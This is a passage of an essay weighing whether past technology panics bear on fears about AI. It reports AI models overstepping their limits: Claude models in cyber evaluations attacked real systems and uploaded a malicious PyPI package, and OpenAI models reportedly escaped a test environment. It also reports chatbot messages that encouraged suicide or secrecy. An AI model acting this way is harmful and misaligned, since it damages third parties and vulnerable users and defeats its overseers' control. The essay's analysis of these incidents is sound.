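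Andreessen credited the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old alarms about new inventions, with making the pattern "vividly clear". The writer Louis Anslow runs it to "jog our collective memories" about such reactions, according to Freethink's *Louis Anslow*. In March 2023 the archive's newsletter published a guest post, *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (McKenzie, 2023). It compared Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, with Paul Ehrlich, a biologist who predicted in 1968 that overpopulation would soon cause famine on a huge scale.

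Ehrlich is a better comparison than Wertham because, like Yudkowsky, he warned of mass death, and the dates he gave have passed. But Ehrlich was wrong about food, so McKenzie has to argue about AI itself to show that Yudkowsky is wrong too. He does so only briefly, saying for example that a computer can master chess by playing itself millions of times but cannot master the real world that way.

Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated Andreessen's essay, asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted a bad outcome from a new technology and, if so, where those people were in the Pessimists Archive.

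Some of the fears in the archive's favourite examples were also less foolish than they look. In *The only AI fear to take seriously*, McBride promotes an interview in which Anslow discusses how coffee "sparked a moral panic and helped trigger the Enlightenment". McBride co-founded the Rational Optimist Society, whose newsletter carries the line "Optimists Make Money". The blog Astral Codex Ten points out that kings and queens feared coffee houses would breed revolution, and that people who met in them did help to bring about revolutions in England and France. Like the popes who worried about heresy, these monarchs were right about what would happen, though most people today are glad it did.

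Sarah Guo, another investor, told a panel at the DealBook Summit in New York that apocalyptic fears were typical, and that people had once seen trains, electricity and other inventions as "the end of the world". Her firm, Conviction, specialises in AI and backs companies such as Mistral and Harvey, according to AI Engineer's conference biography, *Sarah Guo*.

Her history is doubtful. Some Victorians did worry that the motion of trains could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires after one killed a lineman in public in 1889, but neither group predicted the end of the world. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) finds no apocalyptic fears about technology in the early Industrial Revolution either. Benjamin Franklin, who watched the first hot air balloons, realised that air power would transform war and hoped it would persuade rulers that war was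 folly.

At a trade fair in June 2026, Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, compared an American block on foreigners' use of two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos 5, to banning the printing press. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he also accused companies like Anthropic of lobbying to make open-source AI illegal, and said that the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire had tried to resist printing. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is committed to open source and raised €1 billion earlier in the year.

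LeCun's comparison would be fairer if he had described the Church's policy more accurately. Leo X praised printing but required printers to get approval before publishing. That resembles requiring companies to get approval before releasing a powerful model, and someone can oppose both rules without calling either a ban. Nobody has found the decree that supposedly outlawed printing in the Ottoman Empire.

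People who warn about AI have interests of their own. Grady and Castro note that Yudkowsky's organisation received nearly $15 million in grants from 2016 to 2020, and Andreessen says that AI safety experts are "paid to be doomers". The experts' funding is a good reason to check their claims, just as Andreessen's investments are a good reason to check his, but having an interest does not make either side wrong.

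### Four claims that sound alike

People who bring up old panics may be making any of four claims about AI:

- AI will do no great harm. Andreessen says this about most of the dangers he discusses.
- The public will get used to AI. The investor Vijay Pande, then a partner at Andreessen's firm, wrote that hardly anyone would want to be without electricity or cars. Pande (2023) continued, "In 30 years, we’ll think the same about A.I."
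- Opposition to AI will fail. Transformer argues this in its essay on the AI backlash.
- Regulating AI will cost more than it saves. Grady and Castro, Pande and LeCun all make some version of this claim.

The claim that opposition will fail can be true even if AI turns out to be terrible. Transformer's main example is the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed new machinery in the 1810s. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them and made machine-breaking a capital crime. Active Luddites never numbered more than a few thousand, in an industry that employed up to a million people, and most of the public stood to gain from cheaper cloth.

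The machines still did the harm that the Luddites feared. In Britain, profits and productivity rose for about three decades before the 1840s, while wages and living standards did not. Economic historians call this period Engels' Pause. Transformer accepts that AI could be more disruptive, with a gap between lost jobs and new ones that is "longer, more severe and maybe unbridgeable", but still predicts that the economic backlash will be "ultimately fruitless". If a technology's critics are right about its dangers, their failure to stop it makes the harm more likely.

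The prediction may also be wrong. Transformer says that workers have very rarely blocked a new technology entirely and for good, which is true of scribes and Luddites. But campaigners drove horror comics off American newsstands, and governments eventually phased out leaded petrol. Transformer also points out that AI threatens lawyers, doctors and writers, who have far more political influence than the textile workers had. In The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily says that many Americans doubt they will be among the winners because of their experience with technology over the last twenty years. If he is right, comparisons with the printing press are unlikely to reassure them.

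Pande's prediction that people will get used to AI is plausible, but it doesn't show that AI will be safe. People got used to cars even though cars kill more than a million people a year. Pande used the comparison with cars and electricity to argue against regulation, but governments regulate both heavily, with driving tests, crash standards and wiring codes. People might be less willing to accept either without these rules.

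The blogger algon33 makes a similar point about changing values in *the doomers were right*. He argues that the people who warned of social change often predicted it correctly, and that later generations stopped minding. One of his examples is Dungeons and Dragons. Critics thought it would make the young comfortable with devils, and now nobody is shocked by a story with a devil as its hero. That is a fair point, but getting used to fictional devils is very different from the suicides that Pulling predicted.

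The case against regulation is the most practical of the four claims, and history helps somewhat in judging it. The Comics Code put artists out of work and removed stories that adults wanted to read, and nobody has shown that it prevented any crime. Reletter's *Pessimists Archive Newsletter* describes a recent issue of the newsletter that offers a closer parallel. New York prevented free legal advice on the radio in 1936 after lawyers' associations protested, and a new bill there would restrict the use of AI for legal aid. The parallel raises the question of whether the bill protects clients or lawyers, but the answer would not help to decide whether AI companies should have to test their models for other dangers.

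Each rule has to be judged on its own costs and benefits, which a general history of panics cannot provide. Grady and Castro admit that some past technologies carried risks, and say that society and markets often adapted to reduce them. Some of that adaptation was regulation. If governments follow their advice and wait for the last stage of the cycle, they will act after the public has stopped worrying, when there is least pressure to act. They will also struggle to tell which stage they are in, since a fear that is about to fade can look much like one that is about to come true.

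McKenzie argues that a pause in AI development would kill people whom new drugs could have saved. He could be right even if AI is dangerous, so a government would have to weigh the deaths a delay might cause against those it might prevent.

### Four fears that differ

"AI panic" also covers several separate fears, and the old cases resemble some of them much more than others. In *Fears of Generative AI Reminiscent of Past Moral Panics*, Magid (2024) begins with a statement by scientists and entrepreneurs about the risk of human extinction. He responds by citing past fears that the telephone would cause deafness and that the sewing machine would put seamstresses out of work. Magid accepts that AI has risks that people need to manage. His worry that exaggerated fears distract from likelier dangers is reasonable, but whether telephones cause deafness has no bearing on whether AI could cause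 extinction.

Of the fears about AI, the fear that chatbots harm children is most like these past panics. As with comics and Dungeons and Dragons, parents worry about something they barely know, which their children use alone or with friends.

The fear that AI will take jobs resembles the scribes' fear of printing, but it has little to do with the panics over comic books and Dungeons and Dragons. Andreessen calls this fear a recurring panic about something that "never happens". He argues that machines make goods cheaper, which leaves people with money to spend on other things and so creates new work, and he notes that the world had more jobs at higher wages in late 2019 than ever before. This is evidence about the total number of jobs, whereas de Strata was complaining about his own, and the scribes did lose their trade. Andreessen's argument could be right about the economy as a whole even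 if many workers never recover.

LeCun calls the warnings about jobs "extremely destructive" and says that a small proportion of high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will take their jobs and cause human extinction (Fortune, 2026). He may be right, but his claim that teenagers are harmed by what they read needs the same kind of evidence that Wertham needed for comics.

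Teachers' fear that students will use AI to cheat, or will stop learning to think, has a very old precedent. Socrates feared that writing would make people forgetful, and de Strata thought that pupils absorbed a text only by copying it out. Grady and Castro cited the headline "The College Essay is Dead" as an example of sensational coverage in 2023. Two years later, Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* was sceptical about other fears of AI, but it said that people blamed chatbots for the death of college writing, "accurately, I'd say".

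The fear of losing control of AI has no real counterpart in the three cases. De Strata thought printed books would corrupt their readers, but he did not expect the books to act on their own. Andreessen traces the fear about AI to the myth of Prometheus and to *Frankenstein*. He argues that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and that it will not come alive any more than a toaster will. He also asks those who worry about this for a testable hypothesis.

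Some of the people building AI now share the fear. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Fortune (2026) says they signed after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed test environment. A program does not have to be alive to escape, so the toaster comparison does not address what worried them. An escape is also the kind of observable event that Andreessen asked for, although it is far from showing that AI could kill everyone.

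Neither comic book publishers in 1954 nor TSR, the publisher of Dungeons and Dragons, warned the public about their own products. Andreessen would reply that some AI executives want regulation because it would shut out their competitors. That motive could explain why a company asks for strict licensing, but it is a weaker explanation for a letter from more than a thousand employees, many of whom would presumably lose money if their companies slowed down.

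### Chatbots and suicide

In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had been talking to a chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen, a princess from *Game of Thrones*. The app was the last thing he had open on his phone, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (2025), and his mother had never heard of it.

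More families have since sued AI companies. In 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. DW's *OpenAI under fire* (2025) reports that they wanted to make sure nothing like it happened again. By that October families of teenagers had filed six suits against Character.AI and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025). The Daily Perspective's *Lawyer Files Wave of Lawsuits Against AI Chatbot Makers Over Teen Deaths* (March 2026) describes a series of wrongful death suits filed by one lawyer, Matthew Bergman. 404 Media's *Tell Everyone* describes the death of an adult, 40-year-old Austin Gordon, who had allegedly come to depend on ChatGPT emotionally.

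Much of this recalls Patricia Pulling, who also blamed a product for her son's death, went to court and collected cases. The *Freethink* article calls Garcia's suit the birth of a moral panic and warns that grief and fear can distort evidence. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* says that people desperately need something to blame for a suicide, and that they have moved from blaming cyberbullying to blaming social media and now AI. Journalists, too, have sometimes treated the question as settled. Fortune published *AI chatbots are harming young people. Regulators are scrambling to keep up* (Nolan, 2025) when the courts were only beginning to consider whether chatbots had contributed to these deaths.

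The sceptics are right that a list of deaths proves little about chatbots in general. Meetali Jain, a lawyer whom Garcia contacted in May 2024, estimated two years later that about 250 people had approached her organisation about harms they attributed to chatbots. The reported harms ranged from lost sleep and emotional dependency to suicide (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2026). Jain's estimate has to be compared with a base rate, as Stackpole did with Pulling's list.

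OpenAI has published some of the figures needed. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15 per cent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. Suppose that those 800 million killed themselves at a rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, which is close to the world average:

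- 800,000,000 × 10 ÷ 100,000 = 80,000 deaths a year

Even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, about 1,500 of its users would die by suicide every week, many of them within days of using it. Jain's 250 contacts over two years would not stand out against that number. But they also cannot prove that chatbots are safe, just as BADD's incomplete list could not prove that Dungeons and Dragons was safe.

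Many of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly figure were presumably in distress already and turned to ChatGPT for help, so the figure is not a count of the chatbot's victims. But with so many people involved, much depends on how it answers. If one in a thousand got a dangerous reply, that would be 1,200 people a week.

A proper study would have to compare chatbot users with similar people who don't use chatbots, which is hard. *ChatGPT will see you now*, an article in Advocate, a magazine for lawyers who represent consumers, says that people with mental illness are the most likely to use chatbots intensively. If so, heavy users would have a higher suicide rate even if chatbots did them some good. In August 2025, Psychiatric Times called its own survey of chatbot harms "necessarily anecdotal" because nobody had systematically monitored or studied those harms.

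Even a perfect comparison of suicide rates would measure only the net effect. If chatbots talked 500 people out of suicide and another 500 into it, the overall rate would stay the same, but the families of the second 500 would still have a case against the companies.

### When the product's words are on record

Nobody recorded the Dungeons and Dragons game that Pulling blamed for her son's death. Any curse in it would have come from another player, since TSR only published the rules. A chatbot, by contrast, writes its own replies to the user, and a record of the conversation often survives.

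In Sewell Setzer's last conversation, he asked the chatbot, "What if I told you I could come home right now?" It replied, "… please do my sweet king." He shot himself seconds later, according to ABA Journal's *Her teenage son killed himself after talking to a chatbot*. The reply does not mention death, and a reader who did not know what happened next might take it for part of a love story. The *Freethink* writer doubts that the chatbot encouraged him to die, but grants that it failed to alert anyone that he was contemplating suicide, which a lawyer could call negligence.

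The chatbot's messages were less ambiguous in an earlier case. In March 2023, a Belgian man who was extremely anxious about climate change killed himself after talking with a chatbot called Eliza for six weeks. His widow gave the logs to journalists. *Deaths linked to chatbots*, an online encyclopedia article, says that the chatbot asked him, "If you wanted to die, why didn't you do it sooner?", and told him they would live together in paradise.

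This is apparently the death that Grady and Castro mention in their list of overblown AI stories. They object that a Belgian newspaper was "dangerously implying a causal link", and compare its report to the nineteenth-century scare about novels. They are right that the timing of a death does not prove its cause. But they do not mention what the chatbot told the man, and a novel, unlike a chatbot, cannot ask a particular reader why he is still alive. The comparison with novels is not entirely reassuring either. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, people reported suicides among young men who identified with its hero, and researchers still call imitative suicide the "Werther effect".

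The psychologist Gary Marcus, whom Grady and Castro also count among the alarmists, predicted in December 2022 that the first death related to a chatbot would come in 2023. In *A few dark words about chatbots and death*, he recalls that it took only a few months. The prediction was safer than it sounds, because with so many people using chatbots, somebody was bound to die after talking to one, but it was still more accurate than the assumption that such stories would be invented.

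A transcript can show whether a chatbot discouraged a user from killing himself and whether the company's safeguards worked, but not whether he would have lived without the chatbot. Lawyers also choose which parts of a long record to put in a complaint. The Raines allege in their complaint that ChatGPT had used the word "suicide" 1,275 times by the time Adam died, about six times as often as he had, according to C4TBH's *Researchers Weigh the Use of AI for Mental Health*. That count is less damning than it sounds, because a chatbot that kept urging someone to call a suicide helpline would also use the word often. *Advocate* repeats a more serious allegation, that ChatGPT encouraged Adam to hide what he had prepared.

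OpenAI said publicly that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises "weigh heavily on us". In court it denied causing Adam's death and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides could be describing the same conversations accurately, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still help with a plan.

Courts can judge that conduct without knowing how chatbots affect the suicide rate. If a doctor encouraged a patient to kill himself, the normal lifespans of the doctor's other patients would not excuse it. The judges still have other questions to settle, such as whether the American constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech. Verfassungsblog (2025) doubts that damages claims are enough to control AI developers, and argues for building safeguards into chatbots that young people use.

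The companies' records could also help with the wider question. If families agreed, researchers could compare the conversations of people who died with those of people in similar distress who survived, and see whether the chatbot answered them differently. Nobody could have done this for Dungeons and Dragons, because the players did not write down what they said to one another.

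## How much should past false alarms lower our estimate of a new danger?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, often heard people argue that AI would be safe because earlier fears had not come true. In 2024, after reading an online post about old fears of coffee, he wrote an essay on this reasoning, which he called the "coffeepocalypse" argument.

In its simplest form, the argument is that people once worried about something and nothing happened, so nothing will happen with AI either. Alexander compares this to arguing that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. He then looks for a more sensible argument behind it.

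People may mention coffee only as a reminder that alarms can be wrong. One example is enough to show that, but it refutes only those who are completely certain of disaster, and few people are. Anyone less certain already accepts that the alarm could be wrong, so the example gives them no reason to worry less, just as hearing that somebody once won the lottery is no reason to expect to win.

People who cite a past panic may also want to remind the listener of others, such as those over marijuana and violent video games, to show how often people worry about nothing. But people also worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. Alexander says that listing false alarms helps only if they are more common than dangers people ignored, and he doubts that anyone has shown this or could. False alarms should be compared with true warnings that people ignored, because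 a danger nobody mentioned is not evidence of how reliable warnings are. Attempts to count true and false warnings have not produced an agreed figure.

Alexander's last idea is that the false alarm over coffee might be one small piece of evidence among many. He imagines someone arguing that Russia will win its war in Ukraine because it has good tanks. If a hundred things matter in a war, someone searching for Russian advantages will find some whichever side is going to win, so hearing about one should hardly change anyone's mind. A comparison picked at random would be slightly more informative, but people who bring up coffee have usually gone looking for an alarm that proved false.

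Alexander admits that his own side argues in the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to start one. Alexander had thought the story was a helpful warning against being sure that superhuman AI is impossible. But it has the same form as the coffee argument, since experts have also been right to call some things impossible, such as perpetual motion machines. He asked his readers to tell him if they caught him arguing this way again.

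### When everyone is always alarmed

Alexander is right about the logic, but he dismisses the argument too early. Someone who cites coffee, comics and Dungeons and Dragons may mean that people raise alarms so readily that an alarm is poor evidence of danger. Orben's history of technology panics supports this. Raising an alarm also carries little personal risk. A columnist who attacks comics gains readers at once, and nobody is likely to hold him to account thirty years later.

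Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 new technologies are dangerous, and that people raise the alarm over 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 60 per cent of the harmless ones. They will then raise 45 true alarms and 570 false ones:

45 ÷ (45 + 570) = 0.07

Hearing an alarm should therefore raise our estimate of the danger from 5 per cent to about 7 per cent. This is the best version of the argument from past panics. If people are alarmed by nearly everything, their alarm is almost no evidence of danger, so our estimate should stay roughly where it was before we heard them, but we have no reason to lower it further. In the example, I assumed at the start that most technologies are safe, and anyone who wants to say the same of AI needs separate grounds for it.

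Past panics show the harm that overreaction can do. The Kellers went to prison, and adult readers lost their horror comics. False alarms also make people less willing to listen to the next warning. These are good reasons to look hard at the evidence before acting.

### Adding the specific evidence

Suppose now that 1 alarm in 20 proves right, and that investigators look into a new one. They find evidence of a kind that is ten times likelier to turn up if the danger is real. For example, it might turn up in 80 per cent of true alarms and 8 per cent of false ones. Of 1,000 alarms, 50 are true and 950 false, so the evidence appears in 40 true cases and 76 false ones:

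40 ÷ (40 + 76) = 0.34

The chance that the danger is real has risen from 5 per cent to about 34 per cent. The alarm is still probably false, but it would be unreasonable to dismiss it just because the other nineteen were false.

The answer depends heavily on both inputs:

| Share of alarms that prove right | Evidence 2 times likelier if the danger is real | 10 times likelier | 100 times likelier |
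|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 2 per cent | 9 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 10 per cent | 34 per cent | 84 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 67 per cent | 91 per cent | 99 per cent |

A list of old panics can help us estimate how often alarms prove right, but only if it was compiled fairly. To judge the strength of the evidence, we have to study the new danger itself. Suppose 18 in 31 alarms prove right, as Mazur found for health warnings. Evidence ten times more likely to turn up when the danger is real than when it is not would then raise the chance that a new alarm is right from 58 to 93 per cent. Evidence can also lower the chance. If we started at 5 per cent and investigators found something ten times more likely to turn up when the danger is not real, the chance would fall to about half of one per cent.

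Counting the same evidence more than once makes it seem stronger than it is. Wertham attributed the words of one boy, Carlisle, to what appeared to be five different boys. Suppose a boy is twice as likely to make such a statement if comics cause crime as if they don't. Five independent statements would then be 32 (2⁵) times as likely, and would raise a 5 per cent chance that comics cause crime to 63 per cent. One statement would raise it only to about 10 per cent.

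### How bad would it be?

Whether to act also depends on the size of the harm. Imagine a precaution that costs $10 million and is sure to work. If the harm would cost $50 million, a 5 per cent chance of it is an expected loss of $2.5 million, and the precaution is not worth buying. At 34 per cent, the expected loss is about $17 million, and the precaution is worth buying. If the harm would cost $1 billion, the precaution is worth buying even at 5 per cent.

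A government that followed this last rule would respond to nineteen false alarms for every real danger. It would spend $200 million on twenty precautions and prevent one loss of $1 billion. Later writers could ridicule the nineteen false alarms and describe them accurately, even though the policy had saved a net $800 million.

The calculation becomes less trustworthy when the harm is enormous. If a disaster would kill everyone, even a tiny chance of it seems to justify almost any sacrifice, including precautions that could themselves kill people. Anyone who can imagine a terrible enough outcome can then demand whatever they like. Alexander concedes that nobody has a good theory of where this kind of reasoning should stop.

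The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add a political objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation they can check, especially when the restriction would burden some people much more than others. Their example is a limit on releasing AI models openly. They don't think a forecaster's guess about extinction is a sufficient explanation.

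### Which past cases does AI belong with?

Statisticians call the set of past cases used to estimate a new one its reference class. An insurer can estimate how likely a driver is to crash by looking at other drivers in the same city. The choice of reference class is much less obvious for unusual events. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on the fear in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. No country had left it before, but a forecaster could count failed negotiations, countries that had withdrawn from treaties, or forced changes of currency.

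The investor Sarah Guo compared AI to trains and electricity. A writer who worries about AI took her talk of "the end of the world" literally and looked for experts who had predicted that trains or electricity would cause human extinction, but found none.

The closest match was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that built it, and leading physicists said it was safe. The writer hoped to find a similar consensus about AI but could not. An online search can easily miss old pamphlets, and the writer admits expecting this result. Still, anyone who thinks experts have often predicted that new machines would cause extinction should be able to give examples.

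Sceptics can compare warnings about AI with predictions of the end of the world in general, which have a terrible record. William Miller's followers in the United States waited for the Second Coming on 22 October 1844. In September 2025 some Christians expected to be taken up to heaven, as others had dozens of times before.

These failures are good evidence against dating the apocalypse from scripture, but weaker evidence against a forecast based on how a machine behaves. A correct prediction of extinction could not appear in the record. Alexander points out that prophecies of mass death short of extinction have come true, citing the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. One of his readers objected that nobody had predicted these long in advance. The objection is reasonable, because people who fear extinction from AI are also describing something that has not yet happened.

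In *The Doomers Were Right* (October 2025), the blogger algon33 lists several supposedly foolish predictions that came true. Machines put textile workers out of work, people stopped learning epic poems by heart once they had books, and divorce became more common after governments made it easier. algon33 also says that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works, but gives no evidence.

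He grants that the doomers got many details wrong and overlooked the benefits, which in his view were usually larger. But he thinks our ancestors would still see our lives as poorer in many ways.

If he is right, alarms have been correct more often than people think. One reader replied that he had picked convenient examples, and that Satanism has remained a tiny religion even though many people play Dungeons and Dragons. Another accepted much of the essay but thought it irrelevant to AI, because it covers warnings of moral decline and not threats to survival. The second reply seems right to me about extinction. People who lose an old custom can come to prefer the new one, as most of us have with printed books, but nobody would survive extinction to adapt to it. The essay is more relevant to fears that AI will change how people work, learn or make friends.

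Even an unbroken run of false alarms would leave some chance that the next alarm is real. A standard formula estimates the chance that something which has not happened in *n* tries will happen on the next one as 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1). After 7 false alarms it gives about 6 per cent, after 20 about 2 per cent, and after 81 about 0.6 per cent. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether we count every threatening invention separately or group them into a few kinds. The formula also assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones, which is what people disagree about.

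One attempt to estimate the danger of superhuman AI from many comparisons put the chance of human extinction by 2070 anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which comparisons were used and how they were combined. Known natural threats such as asteroids gave very low figures, while comparing AI to a newly arrived intelligent species, as humans were to mammoths, gave much higher ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no set of past events is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI to be used to estimate its probability. They also distrust experts' direct estimates. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and skilled forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter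 of the AI experts put it at 12 per cent or more.

These estimates may be too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it for a living. A forecaster's past record would not reveal such a bias. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfectly accurate except that he never puts the probability of any event below 1 per cent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that he was worse than a forecaster without this habit.

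I find this convincing about the numbers, but it is an equally strong objection to the argument from past panics. If nothing in history is similar enough to AI to support an estimate of 3 per cent, then the panic over comic books can't support an estimate of zero either.

### What could people have checked at the time?

People who heard the warnings about comic books in 1954 or Dungeons and Dragons in 1985 could ask how the harm was supposed to come about and whether anyone had compared people who were exposed with people who were not. They could also ask who was giving the warning and what that person stood to gain. They could ask all of this without knowing how later generations would remember the alarm.

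De Strata had an obvious interest in warning that printers would take the scribes' work, but he was right, and it was easy to see how it would happen. His warning that Ovid would corrupt young girls was not based on any comparison.

Comics could have caused harm, since children do imitate what they read. But Thrasher had already explained what was wrong with Wertham's cases, and Hoult's comparison was consistent with a smaller effect as well as a large one. A careful reader in 1954 could therefore have rejected the claim that comics were turning normal children into criminals, while keeping an open mind about their effect on troubled children.

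For Dungeons and Dragons, the most useful check was Stackpole's later calculation of how many suicides to expect among players. Anyone with an estimate of the number of players and a table of suicide rates could have done it in 1985. Pulling had no obvious financial motive at first, but as a bereaved mother she had strong reasons to look for an explanation.

The same checks would have made leaded petrol look dangerous. It had killed workers by 1925, and Hamilton and Henderson, who warned about it, were experts with little to gain.

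I chose these cases knowing how they ended, so they can't prove that the checks work. The self-interest of the person giving a warning is an especially poor guide to whether it is false. In the 1880s Thomas Edison, who had invested in direct current, warned that his rival George Westinghouse's alternating current was deadly, and arranged public electrocutions of animals to frighten people. He stood to gain from exaggerating, but he seems to have believed the danger was real, and overhead wires did kill people.

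### Warnings from the makers

Some of the evidence about the dangers of AI comes from the companies that sell it. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

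In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked login details that the model then used to get into a security company's database.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had disclosed three of the incidents in July. At the time, the company thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation, as the models had written in their reasoning. By September it had tested this explanation by restarting Mythos 5 from various points in the record and editing what it could see to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

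The researchers changed one thing and observed the result, a kind of comparison that Wertham never published. They also built a simulated copy of the situation and tested several models in it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real-world behaviour.

The incidents were also limited. Each involved a single copy of a model working on its assigned task. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything and no sign of goals beyond the exercise. One model stopped after it identified its surroundings as real, though reruns suggested that this was partly luck. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as bad.

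We don't have to rely entirely on the company's word. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests. The evaluation group METR has also agreed to investigate the four incidents independently.

Anthropic has something to gain from its warnings, since they make its models sound powerful and it wants governments to help slow the whole industry down. But it was also more frank than comic book publishers ever were about what was in their advertisements. It admitted that its checks before release had missed the problem and that its first explanation had been too confident.

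These incidents are very strong evidence that an AI model can do real damage while pursuing a task, despite clear signs that it should stop, but much weaker evidence that AI will one day kill everyone. We would expect reckless models if AI is heading for catastrophe, but also if it is an ordinary dangerous technology that engineers will gradually make safer. Evidence that is nearly as likely in either case belongs in the left-hand column of the table.

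The journalist Kevin Roose, who chaired the panel on which Guo spoke, said that people who warn about AI had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended. The writer who had searched for predictions about trains asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had failed, and received none clear enough to count. But this was a weak test, because most of the writer's followers were on the same side.

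Some replies mentioned groups that had demanded strict controls on models no more powerful than ones already in use, which turned out not to be catastrophic. People can want a precaution without predicting a disaster, as they do when they buy fire insurance. But groups that set the threshold for controls too low can still lose the public's trust. The writer accepted that if AI able to take power from humanity had not arrived within about ten years, it would be fair to say the movement had cried wolf.

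### Social media, a case still open

Sometimes the checks give no clear answer even after years of research. For example, many parents now fear that social media makes teenagers depressed and anxious. That fear may turn out to be a false alarm, or it may be justified, as the alarm over leaded petrol was.

Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, two of the best-known critics of social media, summarise their case in After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media*. In a British study of 10,904 fourteen-year-olds, those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to be depressed as those who spent less than one. Unhappy teenagers may go online more, so Haidt and Rausch also cite a review of 32 experiments in which people who cut down on social media reported less depression and anxiety. They add studies from four countries that found that young people's mental health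 worsened as fast internet spread.

They also quote the companies' own staff. In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, found that people who stopped using either one for a week felt less depressed and lonely. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google liable for harming a young user. The verdict concerned one plaintiff and the conduct of two companies, so it can't settle how social media affects teenagers in general.

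In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, however, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) describe the findings on cause and effect as inconclusive. They say randomised trials tend to give small, conflicting or null results. Most of the experiments Haidt and Rausch cite lasted only a week or two. The participants also knew they had given up social media, so they may have felt better partly because they expected to. But someone who quits while her friends stay online may miss out on company, in which case these experiments would understate the benefit of everyone quitting together.

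The psychologist Christopher Ferguson (2026), in *The Kids Are All Right Online*, objects to graphs that show teenagers' distress rising along with smartphone use in the 2010s. He argues that such trends rise and fall for reasons nobody understands, and that a graph of only a few years can make a coincidence look like a cause. Wertham made the same mistake when he linked comic book sales to juvenile crime.

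International comparisons of social media use and wellbeing are also inconclusive. Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026), in *World Happiness Report 2026*, find that heavy users are at risk, especially in Western Europe and English-speaking countries. Among girls in Western Europe, those who spent more than seven hours a day on social media rated their lives almost one point lower, out of ten, than those who spent less than one hour. But young people in the Middle East and North Africa are also heavy users, and their wellbeing has not fallen. In Latin America, using sites for keeping in touch with friends was associated with greater happiness, while heavy use of sites that choose what to show people tended to be associated with less.

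Even official reviews disagree about what the evidence is. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compares three prominent reports on social media and teenagers' mental health. The reports reached different conclusions, and less than 1 per cent of their sources overlapped.

Orben and Matias (2025) argue in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* that research is too slow. They begin with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who killed herself in 2017. A London inquest found that online content had contributed to her death, while scientists were still arguing about whether such content does harm. According to the University of Cambridge's summary of their argument, companies leave safety research to outside scientists, obstruct access to the data, and then cite the lack of firm evidence as a reason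 not to regulate them.

A lack of evidence of harm should reassure us only if somebody has looked hard enough to find any. The makers of leaded petrol benefited from a long absence of such evidence because they paid for the studies. But a company with a safe product can also be obstructive, so secrecy doesn't show that a product is harmful.

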